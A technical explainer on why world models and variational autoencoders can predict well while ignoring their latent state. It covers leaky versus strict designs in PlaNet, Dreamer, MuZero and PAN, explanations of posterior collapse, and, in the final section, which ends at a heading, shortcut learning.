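# When a Sequence Model Bypasses Its Latent State: Causes, Tests and Remedies

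## What the latent state is for and how a model can predict without it

A sequence model uses past inputs to predict what comes next, such as the next word of a text, the next frame of a video, or what a robot's camera will show after the robot turns left. A model that predicts how an environment changes under an agent's actions, as in the robot example, is called a world model. Some sequence models predict directly from the past inputs. Others first compress those inputs into an internal summary, called the latent state, and their designers intend every prediction to come from that summary.

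If the part of the model that makes predictions can also read the record directly, it may predict well even when the latent state holds almost nothing, or holds plenty but has no effect on the output. This failure is hard to see from outside because the predictions are still good. The model is using a bypass, a route from the past to the prediction that does not go through the latent state. The same thing happens in some text generators and in some language models that do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. World models are the easiest place to start because their latent state has an obvious purpose.

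### A key in a drawer

An agent in a study puts a key in the top drawer of a desk and closes the drawer. It spends a minute in the corridor, then comes back and opens the drawer. What will its camera show?

The image just before the drawer opens shows a closed drawer, which looks the same with or without a key inside, so the model needs earlier information to predict whether a key will appear. The history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$ contains all the agent's observations $o$ and actions $a$ up to that point. An encoder turns the history into the latent state $s_t$, which may be a vector of numbers, a discrete code or a sentence such as "key in top drawer". A decoder takes the state and the action "open the drawer" and predicts the next observation. The latent state is meant to be a bottleneck, a restricted channel that information from the history must pass through to reach the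 decoder.

A model usually predicts differently in training than in use. Under teacher forcing, it makes each training prediction from the true preceding data rather than its own predictions, so a mistake on frame 40 does not affect its prediction of frame 41. In a rollout, the model continues from its own predictions. An agent in the corridor considering whether to go back and open the drawer needs a rollout, since no camera images exist yet for either step. For example, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, gave their model five images and a list of actions and had it predict the next 45 frames with no further images.

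### How much the state has to hold

A latent state is sufficient if it retains everything in the history that helps to predict the stated target. For the next observation, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, write this as

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = p(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \quad \text{for all } h_t, a_t.$$

Even when the outcome is uncertain, a predictor given only the state and the action assigns the same probabilities to the possible outcomes as one given the whole history.

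A state can satisfy this equation exactly and still lack information needed for predictions a few steps later. Suppose the agent is in the corridor and every available action moves it by a single step, so no single action will show the inside of the drawer. A state that contains "corridor, facing the study door" and nothing about the key then satisfies the equation, but it can't predict what the agent will see when it reaches the drawer and opens it.

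A belief state closes this gap: it is a summary sufficient for predicting all future observations. In its classical form it is a probability distribution over the true conditions $x$ that the environment might be in. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the rule for updating it, which in this notation reads

$$b'(x') = \eta \, \Omega(o' \mid x', a) \sum_{x} P(x' \mid x, a)\, b(x).$$

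The sum moves the old belief forward in time, $\Omega$ weighs each possibility by how well it explains the new observation, and $\eta$ rescales the result so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the agent leaves the room certain that the key is in the drawer, and a flatmate takes it with probability 0.1 during the next minute. The sum gives 0.9 for "in the drawer" and 0.1 for "flatmate has it". The agent then hears keys jingle as the flatmate walks past, which has probability 0.8 if the flatmate has the key and 0.1 if not. The weights become 0.09 and 0.08, and after rescaling, the belief that the key is still in the drawer is about 53%. This number summarizes all the agent's past evidence about where the key is, so the next update needs only that number, the next action and the next observation.

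The keyless corridor state lacks this ability to update without going back to the history. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023), which works with ranges of possible outcomes instead of probabilities, explicitly requires that the next summary follow from the current summary, the action and the new observation. It also requires that the summary predict observations. The corridor state meets the second requirement while the agent is in the corridor, but no update can recover the missing information about the key once the agent has returned to the desk.

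Whether a latent state is sufficient also depends on what it is used for. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result that, given the true rules of the environment, an exact belief state is enough both to predict observations and to choose optimal actions. A state that is only good enough to predict observations may not be enough to choose actions. Suppose two keys look identical, but only one earns a reward, and the reward never appears on camera. A state that records only "a key" predicts every image correctly, but the agent can't use it to determine which key to fetch.

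Two quantities make these comparisons precise. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are equal. If the true odds of finding the key are 90 to 10 and a model gives 50 to 50, the divergence of the model's distribution from the true one is about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is the number of bits one variable gives about another, and is zero when they are independent. If the desk has eight drawers and the key is equally likely to be in any of them, a state that records the right drawer carries three bits about where the key is. A state that records only "left side" or "right side" carries one bit, and a state that is always the same carries none.

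In these terms, the state is sufficient for the next observation when $I(o_{t+1}; h_t \mid s_t, a_t) = 0$, meaning that the history adds no information about $o_{t+1}$ once the state and action are known. $I(s_t; h_t)$ measures how much information the state contains about the history, but does not show whether the decoder uses any of it, so a state can carry all three bits about the drawer and still have no influence on the prediction.

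### Three designs

Gao and colleagues set out three ways to wire such a model, which differ only in what the predictor can read. The simplest has no latent state at all:

$$o_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t).$$

An ordinary language model that continues a transcript of the agent's day fits this formula. It predicts where the key is by attending to the earlier line that records where the agent put it.

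The leaky model adds a state but leaves the history within the decoder's reach:

$$s_t \sim p(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, h_t, a_t).$$

There are decent reasons to build a leaky model, whose decoder sees the history as well as the state $s_t$. If the encoder misses something, the decoder can make up for it from the history. This is also the easiest design with a language model, since the transcript is already in the input. But information from the history can then reach the prediction either directly or through $s_t$, and nothing in the formula favours the route through $s_t$. Gao and colleagues prove that a leaky model can predict optimally while its state has zero mutual information with the history.

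Strict mediation removes the second route. Once the model has written the latent state, predictions depend only on that state and the action:

$$s_t \sim p(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

The middle step is the transition model, which predicts the next state from the current one. The action appears again in the last step because Gao and colleagues work with text games, where the reply to a command depends on both the command and the resulting situation. If the encoder gives the same state to a history with a key in the drawer and to one without, a strict model must make the same prediction for both, and it will be wrong about at least one. Accurate prediction is therefore evidence that the state holds what it should only if the model is strict.

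### Where existing world models fall

PlaNet, an agent that learned to control simulated robots from camera images, is an early strict design. Its state has two parts, a vector $d_t$ that a recurrent network computes and a code $z_t$ that the encoder samples at random from a distribution:

$$d_t = f(d_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(\cdot \mid d_t, o_t), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid d_t, z_t).$$

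The decoder reads only the pair. In the PlaNet paper, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) route all information about observations through the sampling step to avoid the bypass, which they call "a deterministic shortcut from inputs to reconstructions". They added $d_t$ because a purely random state made it difficult to retain information over many steps.

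Whether PlaNet is strict depends on what counts as the state. If the state were $z_t$ alone, $d_t$ would be a side route, and the decoder could get the key from $d_t$ while $z_t$ represented only a closed drawer. PlaNet instead treats the pair $(d_t, z_t)$ as the state, which leaves no side route because $d_t$ comes only from earlier pairs and actions.

The first three versions of Dreamer, a line of agents that learn their behaviour inside a world model, keep this arrangement. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) gives a single set of equations for all three, with a decoder that reads the same pair, and *MuDreamer* (2024) likewise describes all information about the observations as passing through the hidden state. The second version changed the sampled code from Gaussian numbers to discrete categories but kept the same routing. The encoder receives $o_t$ when it produces $z_t$, so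 decoding $z_t$ back into $o_t$ is reconstruction. A separate predictor, $p(z_t \mid d_t)$, does the forecasting by estimating the code before the image arrives, and the training loss includes the KL divergence between that estimate and the encoder's distribution. In a rollout, the estimate replaces the code.

MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is strict but has a different training target. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the encoder reads the past observations once to produce a root state. Every later state in the search is computed from the preceding state and a candidate action. The model is trained to predict rewards, the value of a position and the move to play, and its state doesn't have to reconstruct observations. If the key has no use in the game, MuZero's state can leave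 it out without making these predictions worse.

Newer systems have moved away from carrying forward a single summary. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two Dreamer variants, TransDreamer and STORM, that replace the recurrent network with a transformer, a network that computes each output from a stored list of earlier inputs. Gao and colleagues identify Dreamer 4 and PAN as world models that relax the strict factorisation. The papers on these two systems confirm this, though neither system is a leaky model in the plain sense.

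*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which is trained in two stages. The first stage trains a tokenizer that compresses video frames into latents. The second freezes the tokenizer and trains a transformer to predict the next frame's latents from the actions and the latents of earlier frames. The transformer receives all its visual information through latents, but no single latent has to summarise the past. The latents for the frame with the closed drawer can represent that frame perfectly without containing anything about the key, because the transformer can attend to the earlier frame where the key was visible. Since the tokenizer is frozen, the prediction loss cannot train it to include the key in later latents. In Minecraft the transformer's context covers 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, and Hafner and colleagues report that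 the model's consistency over time is limited to that span. After a minute in the corridor, which is 1,200 frames, the frame showing the key is no longer in the context.

PAN, a general video world model, is a more mixed case. Liu, Gu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PAN*, first present a minimal version that is strict. The system they built follows different equations:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_{\le t}, a_{\le t}), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}, a_t, o_t).$$

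Each $o_t$ is a short video segment. A language model compresses the past states and actions (the ten most recent rounds in training) into 256 vectors, from which a video decoder produces the next segment. The decoder also receives the previous segment and the text of the action, so information about whatever was visible a moment ago can bypass the vectors. Information about a key that went into the drawer several segments back can reach the decoder only through the 256 vectors, which are a real bottleneck. But the language model computes those vectors afresh at each step with access to the earlier states, so the information does not need to be carried from one state to the next.

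Liu and colleagues write that the latent state "remains the primary carrier of action-conditioned dynamics information". Their own ablation makes this look doubtful. They scored a variant with no language model and no latent state, whose decoder works directly from past video and the action:

| Model | Fidelity to actions | Smoothness of transitions | Consistency over long rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
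| Base video generator | 45.3 | 11.0 | 36.2 |
| PAN without the latent state | 56.8 | 44.6 | 60.9 |
| Full PAN | 58.7 | 53.6 | 64.1 |

PAN gains 13.4 points over the base generator in fidelity to actions, but 11.5 of those points are present before the latent state is added. The state helps more with smoothness. Even these gains are hard to attribute to the state alone, because the full system also went through a second stage of training. The comparison is also between two separate models, so it doesn't show how far the full model relies on its state. Testing that would require altering the state inside the full model and checking whether the video changes.

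Strict mediation can always be satisfied by making the state large enough. Liu and colleagues point out that if an augmented state is defined as the list of all past states and actions, the system again depends only on its state. This is formally correct but makes the term "state" nearly meaningless. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) treats the complete record of observations and actions as the trivial case of a summary that retains everything. Strict mediation is worth requiring only when the state is much smaller than the history.

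### What a bypass costs

If only next-step accuracy matters, a bypass does no harm beyond wasting some computation. A leaky model that ignores its state is a history-only predictor with an unused component, and history-only predictors predict the next step well. Gao and colleagues use one as the upper bound on one-step accuracy.

Bypassing the latent state becomes a problem when something other than the decoder uses the state, most clearly in planning. PlaNet can evaluate thousands of action sequences at every time step because it predicts rewards from the latent state without generating images. Dreamer's policy learns from imagined sequences of states. If the state doesn't include the key, no imagined future will include it either, however well the decoder performs on recorded data.

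A leaky model can still produce rollouts for a while by appending its own predicted observations to the history, much as a language model appends words. The original observation of the key stays in the input. But the input grows with every step, and the model now conditions on its own predictions, although it was trained on real observations. If the rollout has to run from the state alone, a decoder that learned to rely on the history loses its main input.

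A leaky model also can't save memory by discarding the history, because its predictions depend on it. Its latent state is less useful for inspection, too. Researchers decode latent states to find out what a model represents. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), for example, decoded MuZero's hidden states into board positions and found them inaccurate in places, although MuZero plays at a superhuman level. Such an error can affect a strict model's predictions, but a leaky model can predict from the history instead, so finding "drawer empty" in its state doesn't reliably tell a researcher what it will predict when the drawer opens.

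### Other ways a latent state can fail

Three other failures are easy to confuse with a bypass, partly because each of them also leaves the designer with a poor state.

An encoder can collapse by mapping all inputs to one point. In a strict model that has to predict observations, this is obvious at once because the predictions become bad. It can stay hidden when the training target is a latent from the same encoder, because identical latents are trivial to predict. Liu and colleagues cite this kind of collapse as a reason for training PAN to reconstruct video. DreamerV3 is at risk of a milder version because its KL term favors codes that are easy to predict, and codes that carry no information are the easiest. Hafner and colleagues therefore turn that term off whenever the divergence falls below 1.44 bits. A model that bypasses its latent state can also end up with a constant state, but its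 predictions stay good.

A latent state can be too small for the task. Burchi and Timofte (2025) argue in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* that Dreamer's compressed state can lose crucial information, which makes the agent play worse. They gave the state a spatial layout, and their agent became the first to surpass human experts on the survival game Crafter within 10 million environment steps. A larger state is a sensible remedy when the state is too small, but it may not fix a bypass, because the decoder doesn't need the extra capacity.

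The remaining failure is copying. A state that copies the whole history is sufficient, and a strict decoder will use it, but it summarises nothing. A state can also copy the target if the encoder sees the observation that the decoder must produce, as Dreamer's encoder does. Reconstruction is then excellent, but it is no evidence that the model can predict. Dreamer's KL term is there partly to penalise information that the encoder puts into the code and the predictor could not have predicted. When the state copies, it holds too much and the decoder depends on it heavily, which is close to the reverse of a bypass.

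## Why training can leave the latent state unused

A model can leave its latent state unused for two reasons. In many leaky models, the training loss doesn't penalize using the state, but using it doesn't improve predictions either, so the loss is the same whether or not the decoder uses it. In a variational autoencoder, the loss includes a penalty for information in the latent variable. If the decoder can already read the history, using the latent may reduce the rest of the loss by no more than the penalty adds.

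### A state that costs nothing and adds nothing

The proof that a leaky model can predict optimally with an empty state is a construction by Gao and colleagues. The encoder writes the same string $c$ after every history, and the decoder ignores that string and works from the history:

$$s_t = c \ \text{ for all } h_t, \qquad p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, h_t, a_t) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

A decoder with enough capacity can satisfy the second equation, because it receives both $h_t$ and $a_t$. No model can predict better than the true distribution, so the predictions are optimal. The state is a constant, so its entropy is zero and

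$$I(s_t; h_t) = H(s_t) - H(s_t \mid h_t) = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

In the example of the key, the encoder could write "a room" at every step, and the decoder would look up the key in the transcript. The same encoder would fail in a strict model, whose decoder can't read the transcript.

The construction shows that such a solution exists, but not that training finds it. A leaky model whose state encodes "key in top drawer" and whose decoder predicts from the history has exactly the same loss, and so does every model in between. The loss can't distinguish them because the encoder computes the state from the history, so the state adds no information for a decoder that already has the history: $I(o_{t+1}; s_t \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$.

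The outcome of training therefore depends on other factors. A real decoder has limited capacity and may predict better from a short statement about the key than from a line forty turns back, and then the loss does favour a useful state. But if the decoder ignores the state, changing the state has no effect on the prediction, so the prediction loss gives the encoder no signal for improving it.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the leaky models' states still held some information. The researchers scored both predictions and states with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of stated facts that are correct with the share of required facts that the model states. On text-game observations that take at least four facts to describe, their largest leaky model scored 0.693 for its predictions and 0.425 for its states, while the strict model scored 0.706 and 0.531. The leaky model's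 states were clearly worse, though its predictions were nearly as accurate. The researchers call the leaky states uninformative, which seems too strong for a score of 0.425.

### What a latent variable costs

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that reads a whole data point, such as a sentence $x$, and outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over a latent variable $z$. The decoder predicts the sentence from a sample of $z$. The prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, is the distribution of $z$ before any sentence is known. To generate new text, one samples $z$ from the prior and runs the decoder on it.

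Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, so named because it never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. For a decoder that also reads the earlier words $x_{<i}$, the ELBO is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\Big[\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid z, x_{<i})\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The first term of the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the encoder for every departure from the prior. A decoder is leaky if it receives the history $x_{<i}$ when it predicts word $i$.

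There is an important difference from the leaky world model. The VAE's encoder sees the whole sentence, including words that the decoder has yet to predict, so $z$ can contain information that the history lacks. If $z$ were free, the encoder could simply copy the sentence into it. The KL term makes copying expensive. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, use a known identity that splits the average charge in two:

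$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big) = I_q(x; z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the encoder's distribution averaged over all the data. Since the last term can't be negative, the average KL penalty is at least as large as the information the latent carries about the sentence. If the latent records which of eight equally common topics a review is about, the penalty is at least three bits.

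*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) points out that if the decoder can reconstruct the sentence without $z$, the encoder minimizes the training loss by outputting the prior for every sentence. This is called posterior collapse, and it leaves an ordinary language model with an unused input.

### The coding argument

Many researchers blamed collapse on poor optimisation, since early in training $z$ carries little information and the model can avoid the KL penalty by ignoring it. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) argues that a powerful decoder would usually ignore the latent even with perfect optimisation. It treats the VAE as a way to send data in as few bits as possible.

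A sender wants to transmit $x$ to a receiver who has the same model. The sender first transmits $z$, which takes $-\log p(z)$ bits, and then $x$ given $z$, which takes $-\log p(x \mid z)$ bits (with logarithms to base 2). But this wastes something. The encoder usually allows several values of $z$ for the same $x$, and the sender can use the choice among them to carry part of another message. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) describes the procedure: the sender uses bits of the other message in place of random numbers when sampling $z$, and the receiver, having decoded $x$, runs the same encoder and recovers those bits. If the encoder spreads its probability evenly over four values, the choice among them carries two bits of the other message. The average net length is

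$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid x) - \log p(z) - \log p(x \mid z)\big] = -\mathcal{L}(x),$$

so maximising the ELBO is the same as minimising the length of the message.

Chen and colleagues then rewrite this length as

$$-\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big).$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the true posterior, which follows from the prior and the decoder by Bayes' rule. The encoder's $q(z \mid x)$ only approximates it, and the last term is the loss added by the approximation error. Averaged over the data, the first term can't go below the entropy of the data, with or without a latent.

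A sufficiently powerful decoder that reads earlier words can reach this minimum without using $z$. If it ignores $z$, then $x$ provides no evidence about $z$, so the true posterior equals the prior, and an encoder that always outputs the prior matches it exactly. If the decoder does use $z$, the true posterior is usually too complicated for the encoder to match exactly, and the mismatch makes the message longer.

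### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it four times. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. All four tosses give heads.

A decoder that reads only the earlier tosses first predicts heads with probability 0.5. After one head, the chance that the coin is the one biased towards heads is 0.9, so the decoder predicts another head with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. It updates its later predictions in the same way. If the latent instead encodes which coin is being tossed, the decoder can predict heads with probability 0.9 on every toss of the coin biased towards heads.

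| | Probability of heads, from earlier tosses | Bits, from earlier tosses | Bits, with the coin named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the coin | – | – | 1.000 |
| Toss 1 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.152 |
| Toss 2 | 0.82 | 0.286 | 0.152 |
| Toss 3 | 0.890 | 0.168 | 0.152 |
| Toss 4 | 0.899 | 0.154 | 0.152 |
| Total | 0.328 (product) | 1.608 | 1.608 |

The latent saves 0.85 bits on the first toss and 0.13 on the second. By the fourth toss, the earlier tosses have practically identified the coin, and the saving is close to zero. The savings add up to about one bit, which is the number of bits needed to specify the coin. The total is therefore the same with or without the latent, because both methods assign the same probability to the whole sequence.

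With any error in the encoder, the latent method needs more bits than the history-only method. After four heads, the true posterior probability of the heads-biased coin is 0.9998. If the encoder assigns it only 0.9, the KL term falls to 0.53 bits, but one time in ten the decoder receives the wrong coin, and the four heads then take 13.3 bits instead of 0.61. The average total rises to 2.41 bits, while the history-only method still needs 1.61. The decoder could limit the damage by giving the latent less weight and the earlier tosses more, but it would then be closer to ignoring the latent.

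If the decoder cannot see the earlier tosses, then without a latent it has to predict 0.5 each time, which takes four bits. With an accurate latent it needs only 1.61 bits for four heads, and about 2.80 bits averaged over all possible outcomes. The latent, which gained nothing before, now saves more bits than it takes to encode.

The example also qualifies a common description of collapse. *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) attributes it to redundancy: given the earlier tokens, each token is approximately independent of $z$, so $z$ adds nothing. That fits the fourth toss well, but the coin's identity is very useful for predicting the first. A latent can therefore improve some predictions and still bring no net gain once the training penalty for using it is subtracted.

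The argument assumes a decoder that can model the data without the latent. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) concludes that a VAE will use its latent only if the decoder's capacity is sufficiently limited. If a real decoder predicts badly enough from history alone, using the latent can improve the ELBO even with some encoder error. Chen and colleagues expect the decoder to handle whatever it can model locally, with only the remainder going into $z$. They also note that this preference holds only when training optimises the ELBO well, so their argument doesn't establish what happens to a partly trained model.

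### An encoder that lags behind the decoder

He and colleagues study exactly that stage. They rearrange the ELBO as Chen and colleagues do:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big).$$

In this form, the encoder can improve the objective only by matching the true posterior more closely. The decoder can improve it either by fitting the data better or by moving its true posterior closer to the encoder's approximation.

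At the start of training, $z$ and $x$ are nearly independent under both the true posterior and the encoder's approximation of it. The likelihood term then pushes the decoder to use $z$, and the true posterior begins to differ between sentences. But the encoder hasn't learned to track these differences and still outputs roughly the prior. This mismatch adds a penalty, which the decoder can remove by ignoring $z$. Once both distributions equal the prior, the model is at a local optimum that gradient descent can't leave, even if a better solution exists.

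To observe this, He and colleagues generated 20,000 sequences of ten tokens from a recurrent network that received a two-dimensional latent variable, so the data contained useful latent information by construction. They trained a VAE with a one-dimensional latent on these sequences. For 500 validation sequences, they compared the mean of the encoder's distribution with the mean of the true posterior, which they approximated on a fine grid. Both means started near zero for every sequence. The true posterior means then spread out while the encoder's means stayed near zero. Eventually the true posterior means also returned to near zero, and the model collapsed.

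One remedy is to update the encoder more often. Before each decoder update, an inner loop trains the encoder until the ELBO stops improving, which typically takes 30 to 100 updates. Training returns to the ordinary procedure once the mutual information between $z$ and the data stops rising on the validation set, usually within five passes through the training data. With this change, the encoder's means followed the true posterior's means on synthetic sequences, and the model did not collapse.

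He and colleagues also tested the method on text from Yahoo and Yelp and on OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten character images. The values below are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The first three columns give the negative log-likelihood of held-out data, where lower is better.

| Data | No latent | Ordinary VAE | VAE with extra encoder updates | Mutual information, ordinary VAE | Mutual information, extra updates |
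|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 328.0 | 329.0 | 328.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Yelp | 358.1 | 358.3 | 356.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| OMNIGLOT | 89.73 | 89.41 | 89.05 | 1.43 | 2.19 |

The extra encoder updates prevented collapse on both text datasets without any change to the decoder or the objective. In single runs on Yelp, mutual information rose from 1.0 with ten encoder updates per decoder update to 2.5 with thirty. The extra updates increased training time from 5.4 to 11.8 hours on Yahoo and from 5.8 to 21.4 hours on Yelp.

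The evidence that the new solutions are better is weaker. On Yelp, the model with a working latent beats the model without one by 1.2 nats. On Yahoo it doesn't beat it, and the 0.2-nat difference is within the variation between runs. It did better on Yahoo, reaching 326.7 nats, only when He and colleagues also phased in the KL term gradually. Without that change, the Yahoo result looks similar to the tie in the coin example, where the latent carries information but the fit is no better.

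These likelihoods also differ from the ELBO, which is the quantity in Chen and colleagues' argument. The ELBO includes the full penalty for encoder error, while the likelihoods that He and colleagues report are tighter estimates, based on 500 weighted samples of $z$, that remove much of that penalty. A model that uses its latent therefore compares more favourably in the table than it would on the training objective. So the experiments show that lag causes collapse in these models, but they don't show that the coding argument is wrong.

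### Collapse as a property of the model

Better encoder training can't help if the decoder's output doesn't depend on $z$. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that this condition is equivalent to collapse of the true posterior. They call a latent variable non-identifiable when the probability of the observed data is the same for every value of $z$. By Bayes' rule,

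$$p(z \mid x) \propto p(z)\, p(x \mid z).$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior for every $x$ exactly when $p(x \mid z)$ is the same for every $z$. In the coin example, the history-only decoder assigns probability 0.328 to four heads whichever coin $z$ indicates, so observing four heads gives no information about $z$, and even a perfect encoder would output the prior.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with data from two well-separated clusters and a model whose latent is a cluster label. The likelihood is maximized both when each label corresponds to one cluster and when both labels produce the same mixture of the two clusters, which makes the label useless. As in the leaky world model, maximizing likelihood does not favor using the latent, but here the problem arises without any sequence or history. If the data come from a single cluster, a collapsed label is correct because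 there is nothing for it to record.

Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't quite support their conclusion that collapse arises mainly from the model and the data, not from inference or optimisation. The theorem applies at any fixed setting of the parameters, including one that a lagging encoder helped to produce, and it doesn't determine which of several equally well-fitting settings training will reach. It also covers only the true posterior. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder can collapse while the true posterior does not, and He and colleagues observed this in the middle of training. The two accounts are compatible, because a lagging encoder can lead training to a collapsed solution in which the decoder's latent variable is non-identifiable.

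Their own remedy restricts the decoder to functions that give a different output distribution for every value of $z$. This rules out exact collapse by construction, although two different distributions can still be almost identical. For text, the decoder continues to read the earlier words. Wang and colleagues compared it with He and colleagues' method on subsampled Yahoo and Yelp data:

| | Yahoo, mutual information | Yahoo, log-likelihood | Yelp, mutual information | Yelp, log-likelihood |
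|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.0 | −519.7 | 0.0 | −635.9 |
| Extra encoder updates | 0.4 | −518.6 | 0.1 | −631.0 |
| Restricted decoder | 1.1 | −519.5 | 0.9 | −634.2 |

Higher is better in every column. The restricted decoder kept more information in the latent, but the model with extra encoder updates fitted both datasets better. The extra updates were also much less effective here than in He and colleagues' own experiments, where mutual information reached 3.0 and 2.4. The data and set-ups differ, so this is not a direct failure to replicate, but it suggests that the size of the effect depends on the set-up. On Yelp, the model with extra updates had a KL term of 3.6 but mutual information of only 0.1. By the identity given earlier, nearly all of that KL term came from a mismatch between the average latent distribution and the prior, not from information about the text.

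### What linear models show

Researchers can solve some linear models exactly, which makes it possible to see whether collapse needs a powerful decoder at all. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analyse a VAE whose decoder is

$$p(x \mid z) = \mathcal{N}(Wz + \mu,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The matrix $W$ maps the latent to the data, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance that the decoder assumes in each measurement. A latent dimension is unused when its column of $W$ is zero. The decoder is weak and can't read any history, yet the model can still collapse. If $\sigma^2$ is large, the model can treat real variation in the data as noise, so it gains nothing by using the latent to explain that variation.

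Lucas and colleagues prove that the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the exact likelihood, so the approximation behind the ELBO doesn't cause collapse in this model. Lag doesn't cause it either, because an encoder that matched the true posterior perfectly would still collapse. Wang and colleagues reached a similar result without an encoder, by sampling from the true posterior of a small linear model. As they raised the noise, the posterior moved towards the prior, and it collapsed at $\sigma = 1.5$.

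Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, derive an exact threshold. They multiply the KL term by a weight $\beta$, which is 1 in an ordinary VAE. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along its $i$-th principal direction, the latent drops that direction when

$$\lambda_i \le \beta \sigma^2.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the latent keeps a direction with variance 4 and drops one with variance 0.5. With $\beta = 5$ it drops both. Changing the variance of the prior doesn't affect which directions are kept, because it doesn't appear in the condition. In experiments, small nonlinear networks collapsed completely at $\beta$ of about 14 on synthetic data and about 5 on images of handwritten digits, close to the predicted values.

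The two papers disagree about whether learning $\sigma^2$ from the data solves the problem. Lucas and colleagues argue that the model has to learn it to use the latent fully, because a lower noise level turns collapsed solutions into points that training can leave. Wang and Ziyin show that some datasets still produce complete collapse when the noise level is learned, and that fixing it at a small enough value can prevent this. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because in some of these datasets the latent has no structure to capture. If the data vary equally in every direction, for example, noise of the right size explains them completely, and a learned $\sigma^2$ leads to collapse.

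For complete collapse, Wang and Ziyin also prove that the collapsed solution is either the best one available or a point that gradient descent can leave. Their linear model therefore lacks the trap that He and colleagues describe, in which training stops at total collapse although a better solution exists. But this is weak evidence about text VAEs, whose decoders are nonlinear and take the history as input. Wang and Ziyin also note that they analysed the shape of the loss, not the path training takes through it.

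### Which explanation applies

Indifference is the relevant explanation for a leaky world model with no KL penalty, so the extra encoder updates proposed by He et al. would do little to help. Those updates work because the ELBO penalises an encoder that fails to match the true posterior. If the loss contains only prediction error and the decoder ignores the state, the encoder has no target to match, however many updates it receives.

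According to the coding argument, a text VAE that doesn't use its latent can do as well as one that does, or better once encoder error is counted. But if the encoder lags behind the true posterior, training may leave the latent unused even when using it would fit the data better, as on Yelp. Extra encoder updates help distinguish these cases. If the model then starts using the latent and the ELBO improves, the ordinary training procedure caused the problem. If the latent remains unused even though the encoder matches the true posterior, the cause is the decoder, the objective or the data.

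The linear results apply most directly to models whose decoders can't read the history. In these models, collapse is visible in the output. In Wang and Ziyin's experiments with handwritten digits, the generated images became blurrier and less varied as latent dimensions collapsed, until the model produced the same image every time. Strict world models that reconstruct images under a KL penalty, such as PlaNet and the first three Dreamers, may also partially collapse. A key that covers only a few pixels contributes little to the variation in the images, so the latent state can lose it with little change in reconstruction error.

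## How this failure compares with other learned shortcuts

Neural networks often meet a training objective in ways their designers did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on the usual test data but fails under changed conditions. The usual test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they can't expose a rule that depends on a coincidence in that distribution.

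The simplest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures. Every star in the training set appears at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures with the same layout correctly. When position no longer predicts shape, its accuracy falls to chance, because it has learned to classify by position.

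### Whether a bypass fits the definition

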